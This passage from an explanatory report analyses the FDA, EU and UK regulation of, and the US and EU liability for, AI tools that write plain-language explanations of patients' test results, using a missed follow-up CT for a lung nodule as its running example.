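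Less trust can help or harm a patient. Skepticism may make her more likely to ask her doctor about an explanation that wrongly calls the nodule harmless, but it could also lead her to skip another CT that the explanation correctly tells her to have. The two experiments measured opinions, so they can't show which effect is larger, and they didn't test whether a disclaimer helps patients notice mistakes.

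### When software counts as a medical device

In the United States, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The maker may then need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. The Cures Act took some decision-support software out of this definition. As FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, software must meet four conditions to qualify for the exclusion:

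1. It doesn't acquire or analyze medical images, or signals from laboratory tests and other equipment.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for the recommendations, so that he doesn't rely primarily on the software.

An explanation tool usually meets the first two criteria because it works from the signed report rather than the scan, and the FDA lists radiology reports and potassium levels as examples of medical information.

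The third condition separates clinician sign-off from direct release. The FDA states that software that supports or gives recommendations to patients or caregivers is a device. Clinician oversight alone does not change this. At an FDA town hall in March 2026, someone asked about software in an ultrasound device that a patient operates under medical oversight. FDA official Aneesh Deoras answered that the software would fail the third condition if it was meant to give the patient recommendations.

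But software that only reports information may not be giving a recommendation, and a separate exclusion covers some software that displays results. The table gives the likely regulatory status of four versions of an explanation tool. The FDA has not ruled on any of them.

| Tool | What it might write about the nodule | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rewrite, direct release | "There is a 6 mm spot in your right lung. The radiologist recommends another CT in 12 months." | Unsettled |
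| Rewrite with advice, direct release | "You have never smoked, so you can wait longer for the next scan." | Probably a device |
| Draft that a clinician edits | Either of the above, in the doctor's inbox | Probably not a device, or one the FDA would leave alone |
| Draft from a tool that also reads the images | "The spot has a smooth edge and is probably harmless." | A device, even if a clinician edits the text |

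### A plain rewrite

The best argument that a plain rewrite is not a device comes from the exclusion for displaying results. The exclusion covers software that transfers, stores, displays or converts the format of test results and a health professional's findings, along with general information about those findings. The radiologist has already decided what the nodule is and what should happen next, and the software only rewords her findings. General definitions, such as what a nodule is, also seem to fit the exclusion.

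However, the exclusion doesn't apply if the maker intends the software to interpret or analyze the results. A language model has to interpret "indeterminate" to explain it, and it chooses which findings to put first. The FDA says in a footnote that software that "solely" displays or prints such information isn't decision support, and a model that rewrites a whole report does more than display or print it.

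Blood tests are harder to fit into the exclusion than scans, because there is usually no doctor's interpretation for the software to repeat. If the software explains what a high liver enzyme may mean for a patient, it has probably interpreted the result itself. A maker could stay closer to the exclusion by limiting the explanation to what the enzyme is and the fact that the patient's result is above the reference range.

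### A rewrite with advice

Once the software tells the woman what to do, its maker can't use the decision-support exclusion, because she is not a health professional. Repeating the radiologist's advice about a CT in 12 months is a borderline case, but the exclusion clearly doesn't apply if the software tells her that she can wait longer because she has never smoked, since that is a new recommendation based on facts about her.

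Paschali and colleagues found that models sometimes add follow-up advice the radiologist didn't give. An occasional mistake like this probably wouldn't make a tool that only rewrites reports a medical device, because the definition depends on what the maker intends. A maker that knew about the problem and did nothing would be in a weaker position.

The emphasis on intent may also help explain why Oracle says its portal gives no medical advice and Sutter says Emmie's personalized advice isn't medical advice. These statements support the claim that the software isn't a medical device, but they don't settle the question if the product is designed to give such advice. Sutter's promise of answers tailored to each patient would make that claim harder to defend.

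Even if a tool is a device, the FDA may choose not to enforce the device requirements. It refers makers of patient software to older policies, under which it already doesn't enforce them for some low-risk software. MedTech Dive describes a comparable case from 2024, when the diabetes company Dexcom added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors to give users personalized recommendations. Dexcom said it didn't need to submit the feature to the FDA first. But those are wellness recommendations, and it is much harder to describe advice about a lung nodule as wellness advice.

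### A draft that a clinician edits

Clinician sign-off gives the maker a much better case for the exclusion, because the software gives its draft to a health professional. The FDA lists "patient data reports and summaries", including discharge papers, among the outputs that can meet the exclusion's third condition. Patients receive discharge papers, so text doesn't seem to lose the exclusion merely because a patient will read it later.

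The FDA's closest example is software that turns a radiologist's findings into a proposed summary for a radiology or pathology report. The summary includes a specific diagnostic recommendation, and a professional is meant to review, revise and finalize it. The example concerns the report itself rather than an explanation for the patient, but the steps are similar. The recommendation is too specific to meet the third condition, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

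But according to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), the same software fails the first condition if it also analyzes the image, and the second if it bases the recommendation on information that nobody can trace to well-understood and accepted sources. The second condition could be a problem for language models, which often give advice without showing its source. A maker could reduce the risk by telling the model to repeat only the radiologist's recommendations, or by having it cite a guideline that the doctor can open.

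The fourth condition depends on whether the doctor can check the draft. Deoras said at the FDA town hall that software with a language model may meet the condition if it sufficiently enables this check. Software that drafts explanations of test results should at least show the source report beside the draft. The FDA doesn't accept software for urgent decisions under this condition, because a clinician would have too little time to review the basis for the advice.

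The FDA recognizes automation bias, which is partly why it considers urgency. But it judges software by what it is designed to let clinicians do, not by how many errors they actually catch. A maker could meet the condition even if a hospital's doctors approved each explanation in three seconds.

The same model may write some explanations for a doctor to edit and others for immediate release, and only the first kind are recommendations to a professional. The FDA looks at each function of a product separately, so the maker would have to justify direct release without relying on doctors' review of other patients' explanations.

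### What the FDA has left open

According to National Law Review, a draft of the FDA guidance covered decision support software for patients and caregivers, but the agency left it out of the final version. That version appeared in September 2022, and the January 2026 update didn't cover it either.

In August 2026, FDA asked for comments by October 19 on generative AI in medical devices. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, doesn't change policy. The paper proposes judging risk by what the software does and by what could happen if its output is wrong. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes a scale for each factor, the first running from giving information to acting autonomously and the second from limited to severe consequences.

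A plain explanation would sit at the informational end of the first scale, and its place on the second would depend on the result. If the FDA judged the tool by its worst plausible mistake, a product that explains every kind of result would look much riskier than one limited to normal blood tests.

The FDA's discussion paper doesn't settle whether such a tool is a device. The law firm Covington, in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), calls this a critical open issue for developers and thinks formal policy could be months or years away. It also notes that the FDA is asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if there is strong monitoring afterward. That could suit direct release if the hospital reads enough of the explanations it has sent. Doctors at Sutter can't see the chats, so the monitoring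 there would have to come from another source.

A maker that can't wait can ask the FDA for a formal view on whether its product is a medical device. Hospitals would be wise to ask the maker whether it has done so.

### Translation into another language

Federal law requires human review of some machine-written health text, but only when the text is a translation. Under 45 CFR 92.201, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation if the text is critical to the rights, benefits or meaningful access of a person with limited English, if accuracy is essential, or if the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language. The rule covers health programs that receive federal money, including most hospitals.

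If software translated the woman's CT report into Spanish, a translator would have to check it before the hospital could rely on it, because radiology reports are full of technical language. The rule wouldn't apply if the software rewrote the report in plain English, although software can misstate "indeterminate" in either language.

A model that writes a Spanish explanation directly from an English report simplifies and translates it at the same time. Mondaq's *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services* says that the federal framework neither clearly includes nor excludes AI translation. A hospital would be taking a risk if it assumed that simplifying a text exempts the translation. Software could instead write the explanation in plain English, removing most of the technical language, and then translate it. Accuracy would still be essential, so the hospital would probably still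 need the translator.

A translator can confirm that the Spanish matches the English but may not notice that the English leaves out a scan. The doctor signing off would notice the omission but may not read Spanish. A Spanish explanation may therefore need two reviewers, and a patient with limited English would wait longer for it. The HHS civil rights office says language assistance must be timely as well as accurate, so the hospital can't delay the explanation for long.

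The rule is part of a 2024 regulation against discrimination in health care. In October 2025, a court struck down parts of the regulation that concerned gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the other provisions remain in force.

### The EU and the UK

European Union rules depend less than American ones on whether the software writes for a patient or a clinician. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, covers software with a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment, and it has no exclusion like the American one for tools that advise professionals. Its Rule 11 puts software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, so an outside body must assess it before sale. Other medical software usually falls into class I, and makers can assess most class I software themselves.

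A maker could argue that a plain-language rewrite has no medical purpose because it only helps a patient understand a decision that a doctor has already made. This argument is much weaker if the text tells the patient what to do next. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed changes that would put more software into lower risk classes.

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required makers of chatbots to ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A fixed explanation in a portal isn't a conversation, so this duty may not cover it. The Act also requires labels on some AI-written text published to inform the public, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This exemption resembles California's, but the labeling rule doesn't cover a private explanation of a scan. The Belgian hospitals that attach explanations to medical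 reports might therefore have no duty under the Act to label them, whether or not a doctor has read them.

If a tool needs an outside assessment under the device rules, the AI Act also treats it as high-risk and requires human oversight, though those duties don't apply yet. Even when they do, oversight won't necessarily require a clinician to read every explanation, since a hospital could monitor the system and stop it when something goes wrong.

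The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Great Britain still uses its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which come from older EU law and leave much medical software in class I. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. The closest official guidance concerns AI scribes, which turn a consultation into notes. NHS England said in April 2025 that a scribe using generative AI to summarize would probably count as a medical device. A tool that summarizes a CT report for a patient does something similar, so it would probably count as one too, even if a doctor approves each text.

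## Who is liable when an explanation is wrong

No reported court decision appears to concern an AI-written explanation of a test result. Lawyers have to predict liability from cases about missed results and faulty medical software, and they can predict it with more confidence for doctors than for software companies.

Suppose the explanation describes the woman's 6 mm nodule accurately but leaves out the radiologist's recommendation for a repeat CT in 12 months. She assumes she has nothing more to do and doesn't come back. Three years later, doctors find a lung cancer that has already spread. The radiologist's full report has been in her patient portal the whole time.

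### What she would have to prove

In the United States, the patient would have to prove that each defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it, and caused her damage by doing so.

The patient's late-stage cancer is the damage. Whether a doctor owed a duty is rarely disputed, and in most states a radiologist owes one even to a patient the radiologist has never met. To decide whether a doctor breached that duty, courts usually ask what other doctors in the same specialty would have done, according to *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, a 2024 brief by the Stanford legal scholars Mello and Guha.

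Causation may be the hardest part to prove. The woman has to show that she would have had the scan if the explanation had mentioned it, that the scan would have revealed the cancer, and that earlier treatment would have helped. Suppose timely treatment would have given her a 45% chance of survival and the delay cut it to 15%. Under the traditional rule, she can't recover for losing her life expectancy, because she would probably have died even with timely treatment. Some states instead compensate patients for the lost chance, here 30 percentage points, so she might receive 30% of the full damages.

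She can sue several defendants at once. The table gives the most likely claim against each.

| Defendant | Radiologist signs off | Ordering clinician signs off | Direct release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | She approved a text that left out her own recommendation | Probably none, since her report was correct | Probably none, since her report was correct |
| Ordering clinician | He didn't make sure the patient knew about the scan | He approved the omission and didn't tell her about the scan in any other way | He didn't make sure the patient knew about the scan |
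| Hospital | Its employees' mistakes, and its choice and monitoring of the tool | Its employees' mistakes, and its choice and monitoring of the tool | Its decision to release unread text, and any employee's failure to follow up |
| Vendor | Faulty software, though it can point to the radiologist's review | Faulty software, though it can point to the ordering clinician's review | Faulty software, with no reviewer to point to |

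The ordering clinician's duty to follow up and an employer's liability for its employees are well-established law, but the claims about liability for the explanation itself are predictions.

### The ordering clinician has to follow up anyway

A doctor who orders a test generally has to act on the result and tell the patient about anything important. The woman's doctor received a report recommending another CT, so he should have told her about it whatever the software wrote. Direct release doesn't remove that duty, and he would be the most obvious defendant in all three versions of the case.

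If the doctor who ordered the scan signs off on the explanation, it may be the only message he sends the patient about the scan. By approving an explanation with an omission, he also fails to tell her what to do next. If the radiologist signs off instead, or nobody does, the doctor might assume that the explanation has already told the patient about the scan. That would be risky because he hasn't read it.

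If he phoned her about the repeat CT and she still didn't come, the omission probably didn't cause the delay, and her claims against everyone would be much weaker.

A doctor's duty may grow if more patients get unreviewed advice. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, argue that doctors may eventually have to ask patients whether a chatbot has advised them about their medication. No court seems to have imposed such a duty, and their argument concerns drugs rather than scans. But a doctor at Sutter can't see what Emmie told his patient, so he would have a good reason to ask.

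### The radiologist's second signature

With her first signature, the radiologist sent a correct report to the doctor who requested it. This would normally be enough for a finding that isn't urgent.

If the radiologist also signs the explanation, a court would probably find that she has to check it with reasonable care, but there is no established practice to judge her by. An expert witness for the woman could say that any careful radiologist would have noticed that her own recommendation was missing. The defense could cite Biro's simulation, in which most physicians missed each error, as evidence that competent doctors overlook such errors. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, which discusses AI advice in general, predicts that patients will struggle to prove negligence if even experienced clinicians can't pick up the errors.

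The argument is weaker for this omission than for a subtle misdiagnosis, because the radiologist only had to compare two short texts. She will also find it hard to claim that she compared them if the software's records show that she approved the explanation after three seconds.

### The hospital as employer and as buyer

A hospital generally has to pay for harm its employees negligently cause at work. But many radiologists work for separate practices, and the hospital may then be liable for their negligence only if the patient reasonably believed they worked for the hospital.

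Many states also allow a claim against the hospital for its own carelessness. Mello and Guha describe *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, in which patients accused a hospital of failing to update the software on a surgical microscope. They could sue for ordinary negligence instead of malpractice. The woman could similarly argue that the hospital chose a poor tool, didn't test it on reports that recommend another scan, or ignored earlier omissions.

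Under direct release, this would be her main claim about the explanation, since no clinician read it. Her lawyer would ask why the hospital didn't at least check that the text mentioned the recommended CT, a check that could take about ten seconds. The hospital would have a better answer if it had audited a large sample of explanations and found very few omissions.

The hospital keeps its own responsibility after a doctor signs off on an explanation. Mello and Guha say that an AI tool's liability risk depends on how likely it is to make errors, how likely someone is to catch them in time, how much harm they could do, and how likely the injured patient is to win compensation. They add that the chance of catching an error depends partly on how much time people have. A court could therefore examine a hospital's decision to have a doctor approve 100 explanations between appointments.

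### The correct report was in the portal

Every defendant could point out that the woman had access to the radiologist's report. In most states, a jury can reduce her damages by her share of the fault, and in a few states any fault on her part could end the claim.

This defense is stronger here than it would be for many other errors. Patients may not know what "indeterminate" means, but "Recommend repeat CT in 12 months" is fairly plain English. The hospital's records may also show that she opened the report.

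The woman could reply that the hospital gave her an explanation so that she wouldn't have to interpret the report herself. She could cite the Colorado study, in which volunteers often missed the main point of a source report. A jury might well agree that she was entitled to rely on the hospital's explanation, especially if the hospital displayed it above the report and called it a summary.

A warning that AI wrote the text, as California requires for unreviewed explanations, would probably help the defendants only a little. The warning might tell her to ask her doctor before making a decision, but she didn't know there was a decision to make.

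The defense could count against the ordering clinician, because the report that the woman supposedly should have understood also contained the instruction for him to arrange a scan.

### Suing the vendor

Patients have found it hard to win lawsuits against software companies. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI or other software, in and outside health care. Courts hesitated to apply product liability law because software isn't a tangible object. Plaintiffs also struggled when they could show that the software had made an error but not identify the design flaw behind it.

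The woman can easily show that the repeat scan is missing, but it's harder to show why the model dropped it. The model might include the scan if someone ran the same report again. Her best approach may be to criticize the software around the model. If the vendor could have added a simple check for recommended tests and didn't, she can point to a specific flaw and a safer alternative design, which most states require in claims against manufacturers.

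Federal law blocks some injury claims in state courts over certain medical devices that the FDA has already reviewed. A vendor that has kept its product out of the FDA's device process can't use that defense.

### The learned intermediary doctrine

Drug companies don't usually have to warn patients directly about a prescription drug's risks. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, an adequate warning to the prescribing doctor is enough, because the doctor knows the patient and can decide what to tell them. Bexis (2026), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device makers, reports support for the rule in all 50 states, including 37 where the highest court or a statute has adopted it.

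If a clinician signs off on an explanation, the tool's vendor could try to use the same defense. It would argue that it warned the hospital and its doctors that drafts may omit follow-up recommendations, and that the doctor was supposed to check. Even then the defense is uncertain, because courts developed it for prescription drugs and devices, and it covers only claims about missing warnings.

Direct release weakens the learned intermediary defense because no doctor reviews the explanation before the patient receives it. Etkin and Joralemon write that courts have consistently held that a manufacturer owes its duty directly to the patient when there is no learned intermediary. They consider it unsettled which legal theory would then apply to an AI developer. The vendor might still argue that the hospital was an informed buyer and should have warned its patients.

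Some scholars think the doctrine suits AI poorly even when a doctor is involved. Tschider (2025), in *Healthcare AI's Unlearned Intermediaries*, warns that courts' reliance on physician expertise will make injured patients more likely to go without fair compensation. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, an article on AI and misdiagnosis, argues that doctors are less able than developers to detect fluent but fabricated evidence. This objection is strong when a model invents a study that the doctor has no time to look up. It is less convincing for the missing CT, since the doctor, unlike the developer, has the source report.

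### The closest cases

The most relevant decision is probably the Supreme Court of Alabama's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023). A young man with a family history of congenital heart defects had a heart screening, and HeartWise's software wrongly classified him as "normal". He died weeks later. According to the opinion (reproduced on FindLaw), a HeartWise witness testified that no independent doctor reviewed the data before the report went back to the clinic, which gave it to the physician and the patient.

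This resembles direct release, but the physicians were left more exposed to liability than the vendor. Mello and Guha report that the claim against the physicians could go to trial because they allegedly should have questioned the result or reached the right one themselves. The court dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against HeartWise, partly because its license agreement left final decisions to physicians and partly because it wasn't a health care provider under state law.

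A vendor of an unreviewed chatbot would find it harder to use the license argument. HeartWise could say that a physician received the same report as the patient, but physicians at Sutter could hardly make the final decision about an answer from Emmie that they never see.

A federal court in Florida has been more open to claims against AI companies. According to Etkin and Joralemon, the court held in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in May 2025 that a chatbot can be a product in design-defect claims, despite disclaimers in the terms of service. The decision only let the case continue, and the parties settled in January 2026 before an appeals court could review it. The case didn't involve a hospital or a test result, and other courts don't have to follow the decision.

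*عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ؟*, an Arabic article in the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat on medical AI in court, describes two rulings from 2026 that concern evidence rather than fault. A Texas appeals court rejected a petition by Acclarent, which makes an AI-assisted navigation system for sinus surgery, in a dispute over redacted documents. A federal court in Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over some documents about an algorithm that families blame for ending coverage of patients' care. If the woman could obtain similar documents, she might learn whether the vendor knew that its model dropped follow-up recommendations.

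### Someone to answer for the mistake

Supporters of sign-off can argue that it gives the patient a named person to hold responsible. Most legal experts think that a professional who confirms an AI's output remains responsible for the decision, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*. The patient could bring an ordinary malpractice claim instead of testing a new legal theory against a software company. A reviewer who could be sued might also read more carefully.

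The objection is that the reviewer takes the blame for a system she barely controls. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied well-known accidents involving automated systems and how the media covered them. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame and the technology is protected, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Sign-off could easily work this way. The doctor in the earlier example, who approves 20 explanations a day and catches a third of the serious errors, would sign about 30 seriously wrong ones in a year of 230 working days. Few would lead to a lawsuit, but he can't catch every error by trying a little harder at the end of his workday.

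People seem to blame the doctor first. Johns Hopkins researchers found that physicians were consistently viewed as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators, according to *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026). A hospital could treat its reviewers fairly by giving them enough time, limiting how many explanations they approve and agreeing to cover claims against them.

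For the woman with the nodule, sign-off adds little accountability, because her ordering clinician is already answerable for the missed follow-up. Sign-off matters more when the explanation is the only error. If the text told a patient to stop taking a blood thinner and her doctor had done everything right, under direct release she could bring claims against only the hospital and the vendor. Even then, she would have a defendant that can pay. How well sign-off protects patients therefore depends mostly on how many errors it catches, and much less on who signs the text.

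*Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms*, a literature review, describes a proposal, which it attributes to Abràmoff and colleagues, to match liability to control. Developers would be liable for autonomous AI that clinicians use properly, while clinicians would remain liable for assistive AI whose output they can evaluate independently. Developers would therefore be liable for explanations released directly, and clinicians for those they sign off, provided they have time to evaluate the text.

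### What mock jurors think

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that a doctor who disagrees with AI takes a legal risk. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 laypeople read about two radiologists, one who had missed a brain bleed and one who had missed a chest abnormality, and decided whether each was liable. The researchers randomly varied what they told participants about AI, and told one group nothing about it.

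When AI had flagged the problem the radiologist missed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. Bettelheim reports that participants sided with the patient less often when AI had agreed with the radiologist. They also judged the radiologist less harshly if they knew the AI's error rate, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*.

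In the woman's case the roles are reversed, because the radiologist found the nodule and the AI left out the follow-up. The experiment fits better if the hospital uses a second model to check explanations. If that model flagged the missing repeat CT and the doctor dismissed the warning and approved the text, jurors would probably judge him harshly. His lawyer could reply that most of the checker's warnings are false alarms, as 920 of 1,000 were in the earlier example, and the experiment suggests that telling jurors this would help the doctor.

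The same team later found that double-checking AI results could make jurors less likely to blame the radiologist. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether this would hold if the AI itself had missed the abnormality, which is closer to the woman's case. The participants all judged short invented cases, while real jurors hear days of testimony and deliberate together before deciding.

### Contracts and insurance

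A contract between a hospital and a vendor usually determines which of them ultimately pays. Although the patient isn't a party to the contract, HeartWise shows that it can also affect whether the patient can sue the vendor. A hospital should therefore check whether the contract makes its clinicians responsible for every output. If the contract assumes that a clinician reviews each explanation, the hospital may lose any protection the vendor promised when it switches to direct release.

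Mello and Guha think hospitals can negotiate because many AI developers are competing for their business. They suggest that developers pay for errors in a model's output and hospitals pay for poor deployment or misuse. That division can be hard to apply, as the missing CT shows. The hospital would call the omission an error in the output, while the vendor would call releasing the text unread misuse. The contract would have to cover omissions explicitly and specify whether a clinician reviews the text before release.

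Malpractice insurers have published little guidance on unreviewed explanations. Bizcommunity's *Why ChatGPT can’t get you out of a medical malpractice claim*, a trade article from outside the United States, says that insurers treat AI as a tool and that a doctor who signs off on its mistake is liable. It advises doctors to record why they agreed or disagreed with the AI. That is reasonable for a diagnosis, but justifying each routine explanation in writing would take longer than reading it.

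The article doesn't cover AI-written explanations that no doctor has read. A malpractice insurance policy might not clearly include them, so a hospital should ask its insurer before it allows direct release.

In November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' group in the United States, called for laws that protect physicians when AI products harm patients despite proper use (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). The AMA also wants vendors to carry adequate liability insurance, and wants hospitals and vendors to be responsible for harmful errors when doctors have to use a particular product. The proposals come from a lobbying group and are not law, but if lawmakers adopted a broad version, it would weaken the argument that sign-off makes a doctor answerable.

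### Europe's new product liability rules

If the woman lived in the European Union, she might have a much better claim against the vendor. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) explicitly treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they weren't careless. She would have to prove that the software was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

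Member states must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026. As of June, only Hungary had done so and ten others had published drafts, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after December 8. Many existing explanation tools will therefore stay under the 1985 rules, though a substantial update may bring them under the new ones.

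Several rules in the directive would change her case:

- A court can order the vendor to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or causation, or both, once she shows that it is likely. The vendor can try to rebut this.
- The vendor's liability to her doesn't shrink because someone else, such as a doctor who approved the explanation, also contributed to the harm.
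- The vendor can't use a contract to limit its liability to her.

HeartWise's license argument would therefore probably fail against a patient in Europe. Sign-off could still help the vendor. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, given its presentation and foreseeable use. A court might expect less of a draft that the vendor clearly labels for a doctor to check than of a text that goes straight to a patient. But if the vendor knows that doctors approve drafts in seconds, such quick approval is also part of the product's foreseeable use.

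The vendor could still point to the correct report in the portal, because a court may reduce its liability if the patient was also at fault. It might also argue that the explanation is information rather than software. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) says that content such as e-books isn't a product under the directive. The woman would answer that the defect is in the program that dropped the scan. Courts haven't yet decided which view applies to a language model.

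A hospital could also count as a manufacturer, since the term includes anyone who develops a product for their own use or presents themselves as its maker. This could apply to a hospital that builds its own tool around an open model or puts its own name on a vendor's chatbot. National law still governs claims that a doctor or hospital was negligent.

The directive covers medically recognized psychological harm as well as physical injury. A patient wrongly told she has a tumor could therefore have a claim if she develops a recognized condition, but a brief fright wouldn't be enough. The usual 10-year limit on claims can extend to 25 years when a disease is slow to appear, which could matter for some cancers.

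Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament are also divided over whether to bring back separate liability rules for AI. In the UK, the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 that software and AI should count as products under the country's strict liability rules. Its consultation runs until January 14, 2027, and it expects to publish a final report late that year, so a British patient can't yet rely on the change.
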